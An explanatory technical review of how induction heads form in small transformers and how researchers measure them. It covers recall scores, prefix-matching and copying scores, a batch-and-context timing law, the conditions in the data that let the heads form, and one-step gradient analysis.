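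The recall scores differed mainly for $W_O^2$, which learned its associations better from uniform outputs than from bigram outputs. The attention matrices had similar scores in both cases. The triggers were chosen in the same way, so the attention matrices had the same matches to learn. With bigram outputs, however, $W_F$ can already predict many outputs from the current character, which leaves less error for $W_O^2$ to correct, and some characters rarely appear as outputs. Accuracy on bigram outputs would not reveal the resulting gaps in $W_O^2$, because those characters would rarely come up in the test. The recall score gives every character equal weight, so in this case it provides information about performance on unfamiliar data that accuracy on the training distribution does not.

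### Dimension and single gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also varied the embedding dimension, since their account of weight matrices relies on nearly orthogonal vectors. A calculation with the ideal target matrices shows where a smaller dimension should hurt first. Suppose $W_K^1$ stores 255 position pairs, each with strength one, so that the correct answer scores about 1. The highest wrong score for a given input is typically about:

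| Dimension | $W_K^1$, 255 position pairs | $W_O^2$, 65 token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

At 64 dimensions, random variation in the scores would make $W_K^1$ return many wrong positions, while $W_O^2$ would still get nearly all its tokens right. At 32 dimensions, most position pairs would fail. Training can give the associations unequal strengths, so a trained matrix may not match these numbers. Even so, a low recall score can mean either that the matrix has not learned its associations yet or that it has too few dimensions to store them, in which case more training will not help.

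The theoretical part of *Birth of a Transformer* considers how little training could be enough when the dimension is large and data is plentiful. In a simplified setting, one gradient step on $W_O^2$, followed by one on $W_K^2$ and one on $W_K^1$, can store the desired associations. Alongside this analysis, the paper computes recall scores for matrices after a single gradient step.

Recall suits such a test because it depends only on which score is highest. A small step can make the correct score the highest while leaving all the scores almost equal. Suppose a query compares 20 positions, and the correct one scores 0.01 more than each of the others. This counts as correct recall, but softmax gives the correct position only 5.05 per cent of the attention, compared with 5 per cent under uniform attention. Perfect recall after one step therefore shows that the gradient points towards the right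 associations, but not that the model can use them.

The analysis also predicts the weakness at late positions. Wang and Sato restate its result for $W_K^1$, according to which the strength of the association between position $t$ and the one before it is approximately

$$p_t^\top W_K^1 p_{t-1}\approx \frac{C}{t}\left\{\Pr(t_q=t-1)\left(1-\frac1t\right)+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)\right\}.$$

Here $t_q$ is the position where the trigger first occurs, $N$ is the vocabulary size, and $C$ collects the factors that do not depend on $t$. The strength falls with $t$ because it is divided by $t$ and because a first occurrence becomes less likely later in the sequence. For a trigger that makes up 5 per cent of characters, that probability is about 0.04 at $t=6$ and 0.00008 at $t=128$. The second number is far smaller than an error term of order 1/65, so at late positions the formula does not guarantee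 that the step stores the association.

### A gap of unknown length

These experiments show that one matrix can hold most of its target associations while the model still predicts trigger outputs poorly. The freezing experiment shows this most clearly because the researchers controlled which matrices could change. But it can't be used to estimate lead time, the number of training steps between a measure signalling a capability and the capability appearing, because the researchers chose to keep the attention matrices random until iteration 300. Had these matrices stayed frozen permanently, the recall score of $W_O^2$ would have remained high and the induction head would never have formed.

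That hypothetical run would be a false alarm, meaning a high score in a run where the capability never develops. It shows that a high score for $W_O^2$ is not enough to conclude that an induction head will form. The false-alarm rate in ordinary training is unknown, because the published recall experiments include no set of runs in which all the matrices were free to learn and the mechanism still failed to form.

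Joint training produces a natural gap, but Bietti and colleagues were not trying to forecast anything. They did not specify what recall score would count as a warning or what accuracy would show that the induction head had formed, and a forecast can't be scored unless both are set in advance. The attention matrices might give a more reliable warning than $W_O^2$, since the full mechanism can't work until they are learned. The paper does not quantify whether their scores rise before in-context accuracy or along with it.

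The paper also doesn't report the number of random seeds or any error bars. Different starting weights and sequences could shift the rises in both recall and accuracy by many iterations. The freezing experiment and the related result by Han and Ghoshdastidar support the broad order, with $W_O^2$ ahead of the attention matrices. The size of the gap has no comparable support, so it is unclear how much warning a recall score would give, even for this small model.

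## Measuring attention patterns and copying instead

A recall score requires a list of target associations, which nobody can write in advance for an ordinary language model. The model may encode position in another form, and feed-forward layers change the vectors that reach the later heads.

An investigator can instead test what each head does, usually by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens twice and recording where every head attends and how its output changes the logits. This test works in any transformer. Olsson and colleagues applied it to models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, because feed-forward layers made the weights much harder to analyze directly.

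The test also makes no assumption about how a head finds the right position. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the same researchers saw evidence of an induction head that needs no record of the preceding token. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. A recall test built on records of preceding tokens would miss this mechanism, but a test on a repeated sequence would detect it.

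### Three scores from a repeated sequence

Suppose the tokens are K, R, M, T, K, R, M. At the second K, in position 5, an induction head should attend to position 2, which holds the R that followed K the first time. An imaginary head pays the following attention to the correct positions:

| Current position | Current token | Correct position | Attention paid to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K | 2 (R) | 0.6 |
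| 6 | R | 3 (M) | 0.9 |
| 7 | M | 4 (T) | 0.3 |

The head's prefix-matching score is the average of the last column, 0.6. For a block of $s$ random tokens followed by its first $s-1$ tokens again, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, define the score of head $h$ as

$$\mathrm{PM}(h)=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A^{(h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

A head that attends evenly to every available position would score 0.17 on this short sequence. That baseline falls to 0.09 for a block of eight tokens and 0.014 for a block of 50, so published scores are not always comparable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) repeats blocks of up to 50 tokens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) repeats blocks of 8 to 20 tokens and puts the noise level early in training at about 0.1.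 On a block of 50, a score of 0.1 would be about seven times the baseline.

The previous-token score is simpler, since the tokens don't have to repeat. On a random sequence of length $T$, it is the average attention that each position pays to the one before it:

$$\mathrm{PT}(h)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}A^{(h)}_{t,\,t-1}.$$

Chen and colleagues average this over many random sequences, so the result reflects position rather than particular tokens. Uniform attention scores 0.27 on sequences of seven tokens and 0.02 on sequences of 256.

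Neither score depends on what the head does with the information it retrieves. The copying score does. At position $t$, the head adds a vector $z_t=\sum_s A_{t,s}W_OW_Vx_s$ to the residual stream, and its direct contribution to the logit of token $y$ is the dot product of $z_t$ with that token's unembedding vector. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of positions where the current token has occurred before, and $y_t$ is the token that followed it then, the average contribution is

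$$\mathrm{C}(h)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal V} w_U(y_t)^\top z_t .$$

Suppose the imaginary head adds 5 to a token's logit when it attends fully to that token, and nothing to any other logit. The correct tokens' logits then rise by 3.0, 4.5 and 1.5, an average of 3.0. If the head added only 1, the average would be 0.6. If it subtracted 5, the average would be −3.0, and the head would suppress the tokens it attends to. The prefix-matching score is 0.6 in all three cases.

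Logit scales can differ between models, so Aoyama and colleagues use a normalised version called logit attribution. They centre the head's contributions, keep the positive ones and compare the correct token's contribution with those of the other tokens in the sequence. Both versions measure only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its indirect effect through later layers.

Olsson and colleagues define copying as raising the logit of whichever token the head attends to. The formula above instead tracks the correct token, so a head with a perfect output map scores poorly if it attends to the wrong place.

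### Finding copying in the weights

An older test separates copying from attention by using the weights alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the work that first described induction heads. It starts from a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M_{jk}=w_U(j)^\top W_OW_V\,w_E(k).$$

The entry $M_{jk}$ is the amount that full attention to token $k$ adds to the logit of token $j$. In a head that copies, the diagonal entries should be large.

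The test examines the eigenvalues of $M$. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that $M$ simply multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination, so mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying. One way to summarise them is the ratio $\sum\lambda/\sum|\lambda|$, which is 1 when all are positive and −1 when all are negative.

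This measure falls between recall scores and behavioural scores. It requires no text or working attention, but the investigator doesn't have to design targets, because every token should map to itself. The recall score of $W_O^2$ in the simplified transformer from *Birth of a Transformer* uses the same matrix and is the share of columns whose largest entry is on the diagonal.

The two summaries of that matrix can disagree, as these examples with two tokens show:

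$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $M_1$ are 1, so it passes the eigenvalue test perfectly. But attending to the first token raises the second token's logit more than the first's, and the recall score is only 1/2. $M_2$ has a recall of 1, but its eigenvalues are −3 and 1, which give a ratio of −0.5. Adding 2 to every entry of $M_2$ changes all logits equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the matrix becomes the identity, which has a ratio of 1. Recall is the safer summary here because it compares the logits only with each other.

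A second weakness is that in deeper models, the vector that reaches a late head is no longer a plain token embedding, so $M$ may give little information about what the head does in practice. Olsson and colleagues used weight-based tests mainly in small models. In those models, they also measured token matching during training by summing the eigenvalues of a head's token-matching term and scaling the sum by how closely an earlier head resembled an ideal previous-token head.

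### How the scores compare with recall

Each recall score in the induction mechanism has a behavioural counterpart:

| Matrix | Nearest behavioural score | What else affects the behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ | Previous-token score | Strength of the associations, token embeddings |
| $W_K^2$ | Prefix-matching score | Strength of the associations, records from the first layer |
| $W_O^2$ | Copying score | Where the head attends, size of its output |

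Recall and attention scores correspond most closely for $W_K^1$, since the first layer receives the embeddings directly. They differ mainly in that the previous-token attention score also reflects how strongly the head attends to the previous token. A matrix can have perfect recall while the softmax weights it produces are almost even, and the previous-token score would then stay near its baseline. This makes the previous-token score better for checking whether the head can do its job. It also avoids two problems with the printed recall formula, because the model itself compares keys for a given query and excludes later positions, so the investigator doesn't have to choose how to handle either.

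For $W_O^2$ the disagreement could be much larger. Bietti and colleagues found that this matrix can learn its associations while both attention matrices are still random. Suppose attention is spread evenly over 100 different tokens, and the output map adds 5 to a token's logit when that token gets full attention. Each token's logit then rises by 0.05, so logit attribution would show no preference for the correct token. A copying score that tracks the correct token would therefore barely change during the early rise in the recall of $W_O^2$. The eigenvalue test doesn't involve attention, so it should detect that rise.

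### Why prefix matching can't locate the missing part

The prefix-matching score depends on two layers at once. Suppose A is at position 5 and B at position 6, and the first-layer head at position 6 pays a share $a$ of its attention to position 5. The record of A at position 6 then has strength $a$. If $W_K^2$ links A to its record with strength $\beta$, the attention score for position 6 is about $a\beta$ when A comes up again. With $n$ positions to choose from and scores near zero for all the others, softmax gives position 6 a weight of

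$$\frac{e^{a\beta}}{e^{a\beta}+n-1}.$$

With 20 positions, a few combinations produce these results:

| First-layer attention $a$ | Strength $\beta$ | Prefix matching | Recall of $W_K^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Chance |

A prefix-matching score of 0.21 can come from a weak first layer or a weak second layer. Recall can't distinguish the two because it ignores strength, but the previous-token score can, since it would be low if the first layer were weak and high if the second were. In the last two rows, both behavioural scores are at their baselines, and only the recall score shows whether the second layer is ready.

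The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues fits this account. Induction heads formed earlier when the architecture supplied the record of the preceding token, so when the prefix-matching score jumps depends partly on something outside the induction head. The score also needs no changes for the modified architecture, whereas a recall test for the second layer would need a new list of targets.

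Şahin and colleagues demonstrated the dependence on earlier layers more directly. They took a one-billion-parameter model after 5,000 training steps, when layer 4 had previous-token heads but neither it nor any earlier layer had strong prefix-matching heads. They then inserted layer 4's output into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase is small, but the heads responsible also ranked among the model's top five for prefix matching at the end of training. Some heads apparently start with a slight tendency to match prefixes and lack only the input from earlier layers.

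The same technique, known as patching, could test the second layer behaviourally. An investigator could insert good previous-token records at every checkpoint and see whether the later heads can already use them. This would test an ordinary transformer in roughly the way that the recall score of $W_K^2$ tests the simplified one. But a poor result would be ambiguous, because heads at an early checkpoint may read the record from a different direction of the residual stream.

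### Attention without copying

Even a perfect prefix-matching score leaves open whether the head improves the prediction. Olsson and colleagues report both scores for three heads in their 40-layer model:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the right word in another language, but it often doesn't raise the right logit directly. The researchers suspect that later layers process its output further, in which case the copying score understates its usefulness. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads with high prefix matching and negative copying scores. The researchers' definition excludes these heads, though they would look like induction heads from their attention patterns alone.

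*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), measures copying by intervention and so includes the effects of later layers. The researchers build a prompt that repeats a random sequence, then a corrupted version whose first half contains different tokens, so that there is nothing useful to copy. They transfer one head's output from the clean prompt to the corrupted one and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct token $r$:

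$$\mathrm{TokenCopying}(h)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[P(r\mid\text{corrupted, with the clean output of }h)-P(r\mid\text{corrupted})\Big],$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of test tokens. In Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, the correlation between this score and prefix matching was 0.63. Attention therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the heads' causal effects. This figure already includes a correction in favour of the attention score. Feucht and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, since heads often rest their attention on an unimportant token at the start of the prompt.

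They also found heads that copy whole words. When the next word consists of several tokens, these "concept" heads usually attend to its last token rather than its first, so they get low standard scores. Removing the token-copying heads ruined the copying of random tokens but not of English words, because the concept heads could copy those too. Removing the concept heads impaired translation. A test on random tokens is well suited to the strict definition of an induction head, but it misses much of what a large model does when it copies meaningful text.

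Chen and colleagues provide another comparison between attention and output. Their method estimates which training examples promote a given head. For a training example $z$ and a probe $f$ that measures the head's function, the estimated influence is

$$I(z)=-\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla f,$$

where the gradients cover only the head's weights, $L$ is the loss and $H$ describes its curvature. The formula estimates how $f$ would change if the example had slightly more weight in training. In small models from the open Pythia family, repeating the most influential examples made induction heads form sooner, and removing them delayed or weakened the heads.

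The researchers tried two versions of $f$, the direct contribution to the correct token's logit and prefix matching alone. Examples chosen with prefix matching alone (the attention-only probe) had a weaker effect on the head's formation. Since the researchers mostly judged formation by prefix matching, the attention-only probe probably did worse at promoting the quantity it measures. This is good evidence that the output path matters for how the head develops, but weaker evidence about which score best tracks a head during training, since a probe that is poor at selecting data can still show correctly when the head changes.

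On that point, the same study's results support the attention score. The researchers gave a 14-million-parameter model a random pattern A B C, then a gap, then A B, and measured how much the logit of C fell when they set the head's output to zero. This drop grew during the same part of training as prefix matching, and it ranked the training interventions in the same order. For a typical induction head in a small model, attention and usefulness seem to develop together. Individual heads were less stable in their 160-million-parameter model. After one intervention, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, so a researcher who followed only that head might have concluded that the mechanism was disappearing.

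### Four measures in one training run

Aoyama and colleagues compared head scores with the model's predictions in a single run of a 125-million-parameter model. They plotted the highest prefix-matching score and the highest logit attribution of any head, along with two measures of how well the whole model repeated random tokens. These were accuracy, the share of positions where the model ranked the correct token first, and the correct token's mean rank among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

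All four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the rest. Much of this delay may come from the strictness of accuracy as a measure. If the correct token moves from last place to second, its rank improves greatly but accuracy doesn't change. Mean rank, which also measures only the model's predictions, improved together with the head scores, so the delay in accuracy is doubtful evidence that the head scores give early warning.

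Elsewhere the paper states more broadly that predictions always improve after the head scores do. The plotted run supports this for accuracy but not clearly for mean rank. The checkpoints were also far apart, taken every 1 million tokens up to 10 million and then every 10 million up to 100 million, so a slight delay may span only one or two of them. The researchers then used prefix matching as their main measure because the other metrics gave similar results.

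### In-context learning without the jump

Şahin and colleagues devised a training method called HAPAX to test whether in-context learning in general depends on the usual jump in prefix matching. The training text is ordinary, but the loss omits every token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the context, so training doesn't reward copying them. In their main experiment, with a one-billion-parameter model, the method excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

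After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model repeated random tokens with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for a normally trained model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5 per cent, so the loss of training signal can't explain the difference. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads rose abruptly to prefix-matching scores above 80 per cent. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 80 per cent, and it rose gradually, over about 1,800 steps.

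The researchers then tested 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of copying it, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. Average accuracy was 19.5 per cent for HAPAX and 20.6 per cent for normal training. Some prompts happened to contain the right answer in one of their examples. When the researchers excluded these, HAPAX scored 22.1 per cent and normal training 15.1 per cent. Both models acquired the ability at about the same stage of training. A model can therefore learn this kind of task without the usual jump.

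The loss-based measure of in-context learning compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In the normal model, it improved suddenly when calculated over all text, but not when calculated only over tokens that copying could not predict. Chen and colleagues found that speeding up or delaying induction heads moved a similar loss-based score in the same direction, and they took this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. Given the HAPAX results, this shared movement may largely reflect copying.

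Under HAPAX, a training method that removed most of the reward for copying, some heads still attended to the right place. But of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the correct token's logit, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. The attention pattern had partly survived, perhaps because previous-token information is useful for other purposes and later heads can pick it up. Prefix matching alone would therefore have overstated how much of the induction mechanism was left.

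The main comparison uses one random seed, although two further runs on different hardware and a larger pair of models showed similar trends. HAPAX also didn't eliminate copying. At the end of training, the HAPAX model still repeated random tokens about a third as accurately as the normal one, so the experiment can't rule out that a small amount of induction contributed to its performance on the other tasks.

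## Predicting formation from the data and the batch settings

Under HAPAX, changing the training loss removed most of the usual jump in prefix matching. Other parts of the training set-up affect when the jump happens. If they account for most of the variation in timing, a researcher can predict before training starts when an induction head will form, without examining any weight matrices.

Aoyama and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They trained small models on a billion tokens of English web text each, varied the batch size and the context size, and found a simple formula for when induction heads appear. They don't claim that internal measures are useless. To fit the formula, they had to know when heads formed in existing models, and they used an internal measure, the prefix-matching score, to find out.

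### Finding the start of the rise

For each model, the researchers followed the highest prefix-matching score of any head over 30 checkpoints. The curve is flat at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. They fitted three connected straight lines to it, which can be written as

$$s(t)=a+b_1t+b_2\max(0,t-t_1)+b_3\max(0,t-t_2),$$

and took the first bend, $t_1$, as the emergence point. At this point the climb is only beginning. The slope of the middle line, $b_1+b_2$, measures how fast the heads then strengthen.

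Larger batches moved the emergence point to an earlier update and had no clear effect on the slope. Larger contexts also moved it earlier, but made the slope steeper. Longer passages contain more repeated pairs of tokens, so the researchers tested repetition separately. They kept batch size and context length constant and chose natural passages so that a given share contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the slope steeper. Its correlation with the emergence point was −0.64 but not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so there may be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

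### The timing law

Let $B$ be the number of sequences in a batch, $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence and $U$ the number of updates before the emergence point. Aoyama and colleagues ran a linear regression on the logarithms of these quantities for 35 models, including six from the Pythia family. The result was

$$\ln U = 13.26-0.37\ln B-0.62\ln C,
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

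For a batch of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the numerator is about 574,000. In the denominator, $16^{0.37}$ is about 2.79 and $1024^{0.62}$ is about 73.5, so the forecast is roughly 2,800 updates. Each update uses 16,384 tokens, so the predicted emergence point is about 46 million tokens.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23 per cent, and doubling the context size reduces it by 35 per cent. But each update then uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens goes up:

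$$N=UBC=e^{13.26}B^{0.63}C^{0.38}.$$

The Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. For these models, the law predicts formation after only about 390 updates but 820 million tokens, 18 times as many tokens as in the first example. Two studies can therefore report very different token counts for the same transition because their batches differ.

Across the 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, had no significant effect (p = 0.97). But the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide enough that a model a hundred times larger could need anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates.

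Very small models may also be an exception. Chen and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model with the official settings, and its main induction head made the transition between steps 1,200 and 2,000, far later than step 390. The formation windows they chose for larger models ended earlier, by step 1,200 for 31 million parameters, 1,000 for 70 million and 800 for 160 million. These windows extend until a head is fairly strong, so part of the difference could arise because heads strengthen faster in larger models. That wouldn't explain the late start in the 14-million-parameter model, which is outside the range of sizes in the regression.

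### How accurate the forecasts are

The correlation of 0.986 slightly overstates how well the law predicts, because the predicted and observed token counts both contain the known factor $BC$. In cross-validation, a harder test, the researchers fitted the law to 28 models at a time and predicted the other seven. The law explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation. Even this test is somewhat easy, since all six Pythia models share one batch and context setting.

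They also trained six configurations with two additional random seeds. Their published averages appear to be base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. Converted on that assumption, they compare with the law as follows:

| Batch size | Context size | Law (updates) | Average of three seeds | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
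| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

The configuration matters far more than the seed. The average varies 25-fold between configurations, whereas runs that differ only in seed typically vary by a few per cent to 16 per cent. Some of the agreement between seeds may come from the wide spacing of the checkpoints. At a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, checkpoints were about 610 updates apart around the emergence point, so smaller differences are hard to measure.

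The law's errors are larger than the differences between seeds, and they follow a pattern. The law predicted that doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would save 35 per cent of the updates, but the actual saving was only about 11 per cent. Quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 should have saved 40 per cent but saved 16. Extra tokens make the gradient more accurate, but they help little once it is accurate enough. The researchers suspect this kind of saturation as well. When they refitted the law to these six configurations, the exponent for batch size changed from 0.37 to 0.47. The law predicts the approximate time well, but its exponents depend on the configurations used to fit it.

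A forecast also has to specify which change it predicts. When fitted to the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens, the same regression gives about 9,200 updates for the worked example, over three times the figure for prefix matching.

The formula also omits the learning rate and the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The researchers used the same learning rate for all their models. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found that replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent substantially delayed a similar transition. The constant $e^{13.26}$ is therefore specific to a particular training setup.

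### When a longer context causes delay

Other studies also find that the set-up determines the timing, but with the opposite effect of context size. Zucchet and colleagues studied a task in which the correct answer depends on one token in a sequence of length $T$. For a simplified attention layer with $d$-dimensional inputs, they derived the time needed to leave the initial plateau:

$$T_\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\ln\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\big),$$

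where $\varepsilon$ sets how far the loss must fall. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant token has a weight of only $1/T$ and contributes little to the gradient when the sequence is long. In a two-layer transformer, the plateau grew roughly as $T^{0.80}$. Repeating the relevant token within the sequence shortened it.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that the time until an induction head forms in a minimal two-layer model grows in proportion to $N^2$ when $N$ is large. Here $N$ is the number of item-label pairs the model is given before it must output the label of one of the items.

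These tasks train the model on one answer per sequence, so a longer context adds distractors but no more answers to learn from. In ordinary language modelling, the model learns from a prediction at every position, and longer passages also contain more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweigh the difficulty of searching a longer context until the benefits saturate, after which a longer context might delay the formation of the induction head. They saw signs of such a delay at large context sizes but did not establish its cause.

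### Which data let the head form

The timing law applies only if a head forms, and none formed in natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In the web text used by Aoyama and colleagues, more than 95 per cent of these short passages contained no repeated pair, so there was almost nothing to gain from copying. The length itself is not the obstacle, since Tom Lieberum reports, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of four tokens.

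Two numbers, frequency and reliability, describe the repetition in a sequence. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four repeats, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F has no successor.

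The researchers then trained 60 models on artificial text, each with a different combination of the two. They generated the text from the pair statistics of web text and imposed the chosen values on the second half of every 64-token sequence. A fitted curve separates the runs that formed strong heads from the runs that didn't:

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

On this curve, the predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. The required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.16 at 0.9. Reliability matters more than the total amount of repetition. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first led to induction heads. At a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies is of little use because the copied token is wrong nine times out of ten.

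The curve should not be applied to natural text without modification. In 64-token passages of the web text, the frequency is about 0.17 and the reliability about 0.07, far below the 0.30 that the curve requires, yet models trained on such passages still developed induction heads. A likely reason is that natural repetition is concentrated in certain words and documents, such as a name that recurs throughout a story, so copying can be very useful in a minority of passages even when the average is low. In the artificial text, every token had the same repetition rate.

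Other properties of the data mattered mainly near the boundary. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the text had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as natural language does, and also had groups of tokens that behave alike. When the text was generated from a distribution in which the current token doesn't influence the next, prefix matching stayed low even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although the heads' contribution to the correct logit and the model's copying accuracy were high. The researchers have no explanation for this result, which means that whether a head counts as formed can depend on the measure.

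Counts of repeated pairs also don't capture everything in the data that promotes induction heads. Chen and colleagues inserted extra text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as their most influential training samples, controlling for entropy and subject area. This text promoted induction heads less than the influential samples did.

### Influential samples and steady accumulation

If a few special batches triggered the transition, nobody could forecast it from general settings. Chen and colleagues looked for such batches by dividing the formation window into intervals of 100 steps and estimating the influence of every sample on an induction head. The influential samples and the sizes of their influence were evenly distributed over the intervals, yet the induction score, their name for prefix matching, rose sharply within the window.

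They then tried two interventions. In the first, they replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from other parts of the window, as early as step 1,000 and as late as step 2,000. Every replacement raised the induction score more than random samples did, by over three standard errors. In the second, a separate run, they ignored the gradients of 95 per cent of the samples in the window, and the score still rose appreciably. This is less surprising given the timing law, by which a batch one-twentieth the size should need only about three times as many updates.

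The researchers interpret these results as steady accumulation, in which ordinary training text moves the model towards an induction head at a constant rate and the transition comes after enough tokens. They think highly repetitive samples move the model faster, so the transition comes sooner. They also estimate that samples favouring the head outweigh those working against it throughout the window.

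This is good evidence against a special trigger in the data, but it provides little evidence about hidden progress inside the model. Repetitive passages should turn up at a constant rate in any well-shuffled corpus, whatever state the model is in. That constant rate is equally compatible with a matrix that improves steadily from the start and one that barely changes until the other parts are ready. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the model itself. The estimates also cover only the induction head's own weights, so they omit samples that help indirectly by improving the previous-token head. In the 14-million-parameter model, where the researchers swapped the samples, the window began at step 1,000, so the analysis excludes the long flat stretch before it.

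### One forecast for every run

The timing law gives a single time for each configuration. Three runs with a batch size of 16 and a context size of 256 all have a forecast of 6,600 updates, though their actual emergence points differ, and the formula doesn't indicate which will be early. The forecast also stays fixed during training, so at step 2,000 of a run with a forecast of 2,800, it is the same whether $W_O^2$ already stores its associations or has learned nothing.

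Components can form at considerably different times. For the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues chose a formation window for the previous-token head that ended by step 1,200, just as the induction head began to form. A theory of the training set-up can in principle predict a separate time for each component. In the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues, the output weight emerges in a time proportional to $N$, and the two attention weights in times proportional to $N^2$. But these predictions again apply to a configuration, and finding out how far a particular run has got still requires measuring that run.

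## Why a matrix can recall correctly while the model still guesses

In experiments on the trigger-output task, the recall score of the second-layer output matrix $W_O^2$ rose early, while the model still predicted trigger outputs poorly. The matrix may have learned real associations that the attention matrices can't use yet. The score may also overstate what the matrix has learned, since it counts an association as stored however weak it is. A calculation of the first steps of training shows that both effects occur, and roughly how large they are.

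### What one step stores in the output matrix

Bietti and colleagues analyse a simplified version of their task. Each sequence has one trigger, which occurs exactly twice, the second time at the last position, $T$. The model has to predict the character that followed the trigger's first occurrence. All $N$ characters are equally likely, and the trainable matrices start at zero. Each training step uses the average gradient over all possible sequences, so there is no sampling noise.

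With the attention matrices at zero, the second layer attends equally to every position, and $W_O^2$ receives the average $x$ of everything in the sequence. The model gives each character a probability of $1/N$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ then produces

$$W_O^2=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_U(k)\,\big(\mathbb E[x\mid y=k]-\mathbb E[x]\big)^\top .$$

The bracket compares the average input in sequences whose answer $y$ is $k$ with the average input in all sequences. The two groups differ systematically at only one position, the one after the trigger's first occurrence, which always holds the answer. One position makes up $1/T$ of the average, so the vector for $k$ appears in the bracket with a weight of $1/T$. The score linking retrieved character $j$ to prediction $k$ is therefore approximately

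$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2W_V^2\,w_E(j)\approx\frac{\eta}{NT}\Big(\mathbf 1\{j=k\}-\frac1N\Big).$$

The freezing experiment used a step size of 0.2, 65 characters and sequences of length 256. With these values, each correct score is about $1.2\times10^{-5}$ and each wrong one about $-1.8\times10^{-7}$. The correct output has the highest score for every character, so recall is 100 per cent after one step.

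The predictions barely change, for two reasons. First, the associations in $W_O^2$ are extremely weak. Even if the second layer attended only to the right position, the correct logit would rise by just 0.000012, and the loss would stay at the level of guessing. Second, the layer attends evenly across the sequence, and a stronger $W_O^2$ would not overcome this. If the matrix were a million times larger, the logits would reflect how often each character occurs in the sequence. A typical character occurs about four times by chance, give or take two, so the answer's one guaranteed occurrence seldom makes it the most common.

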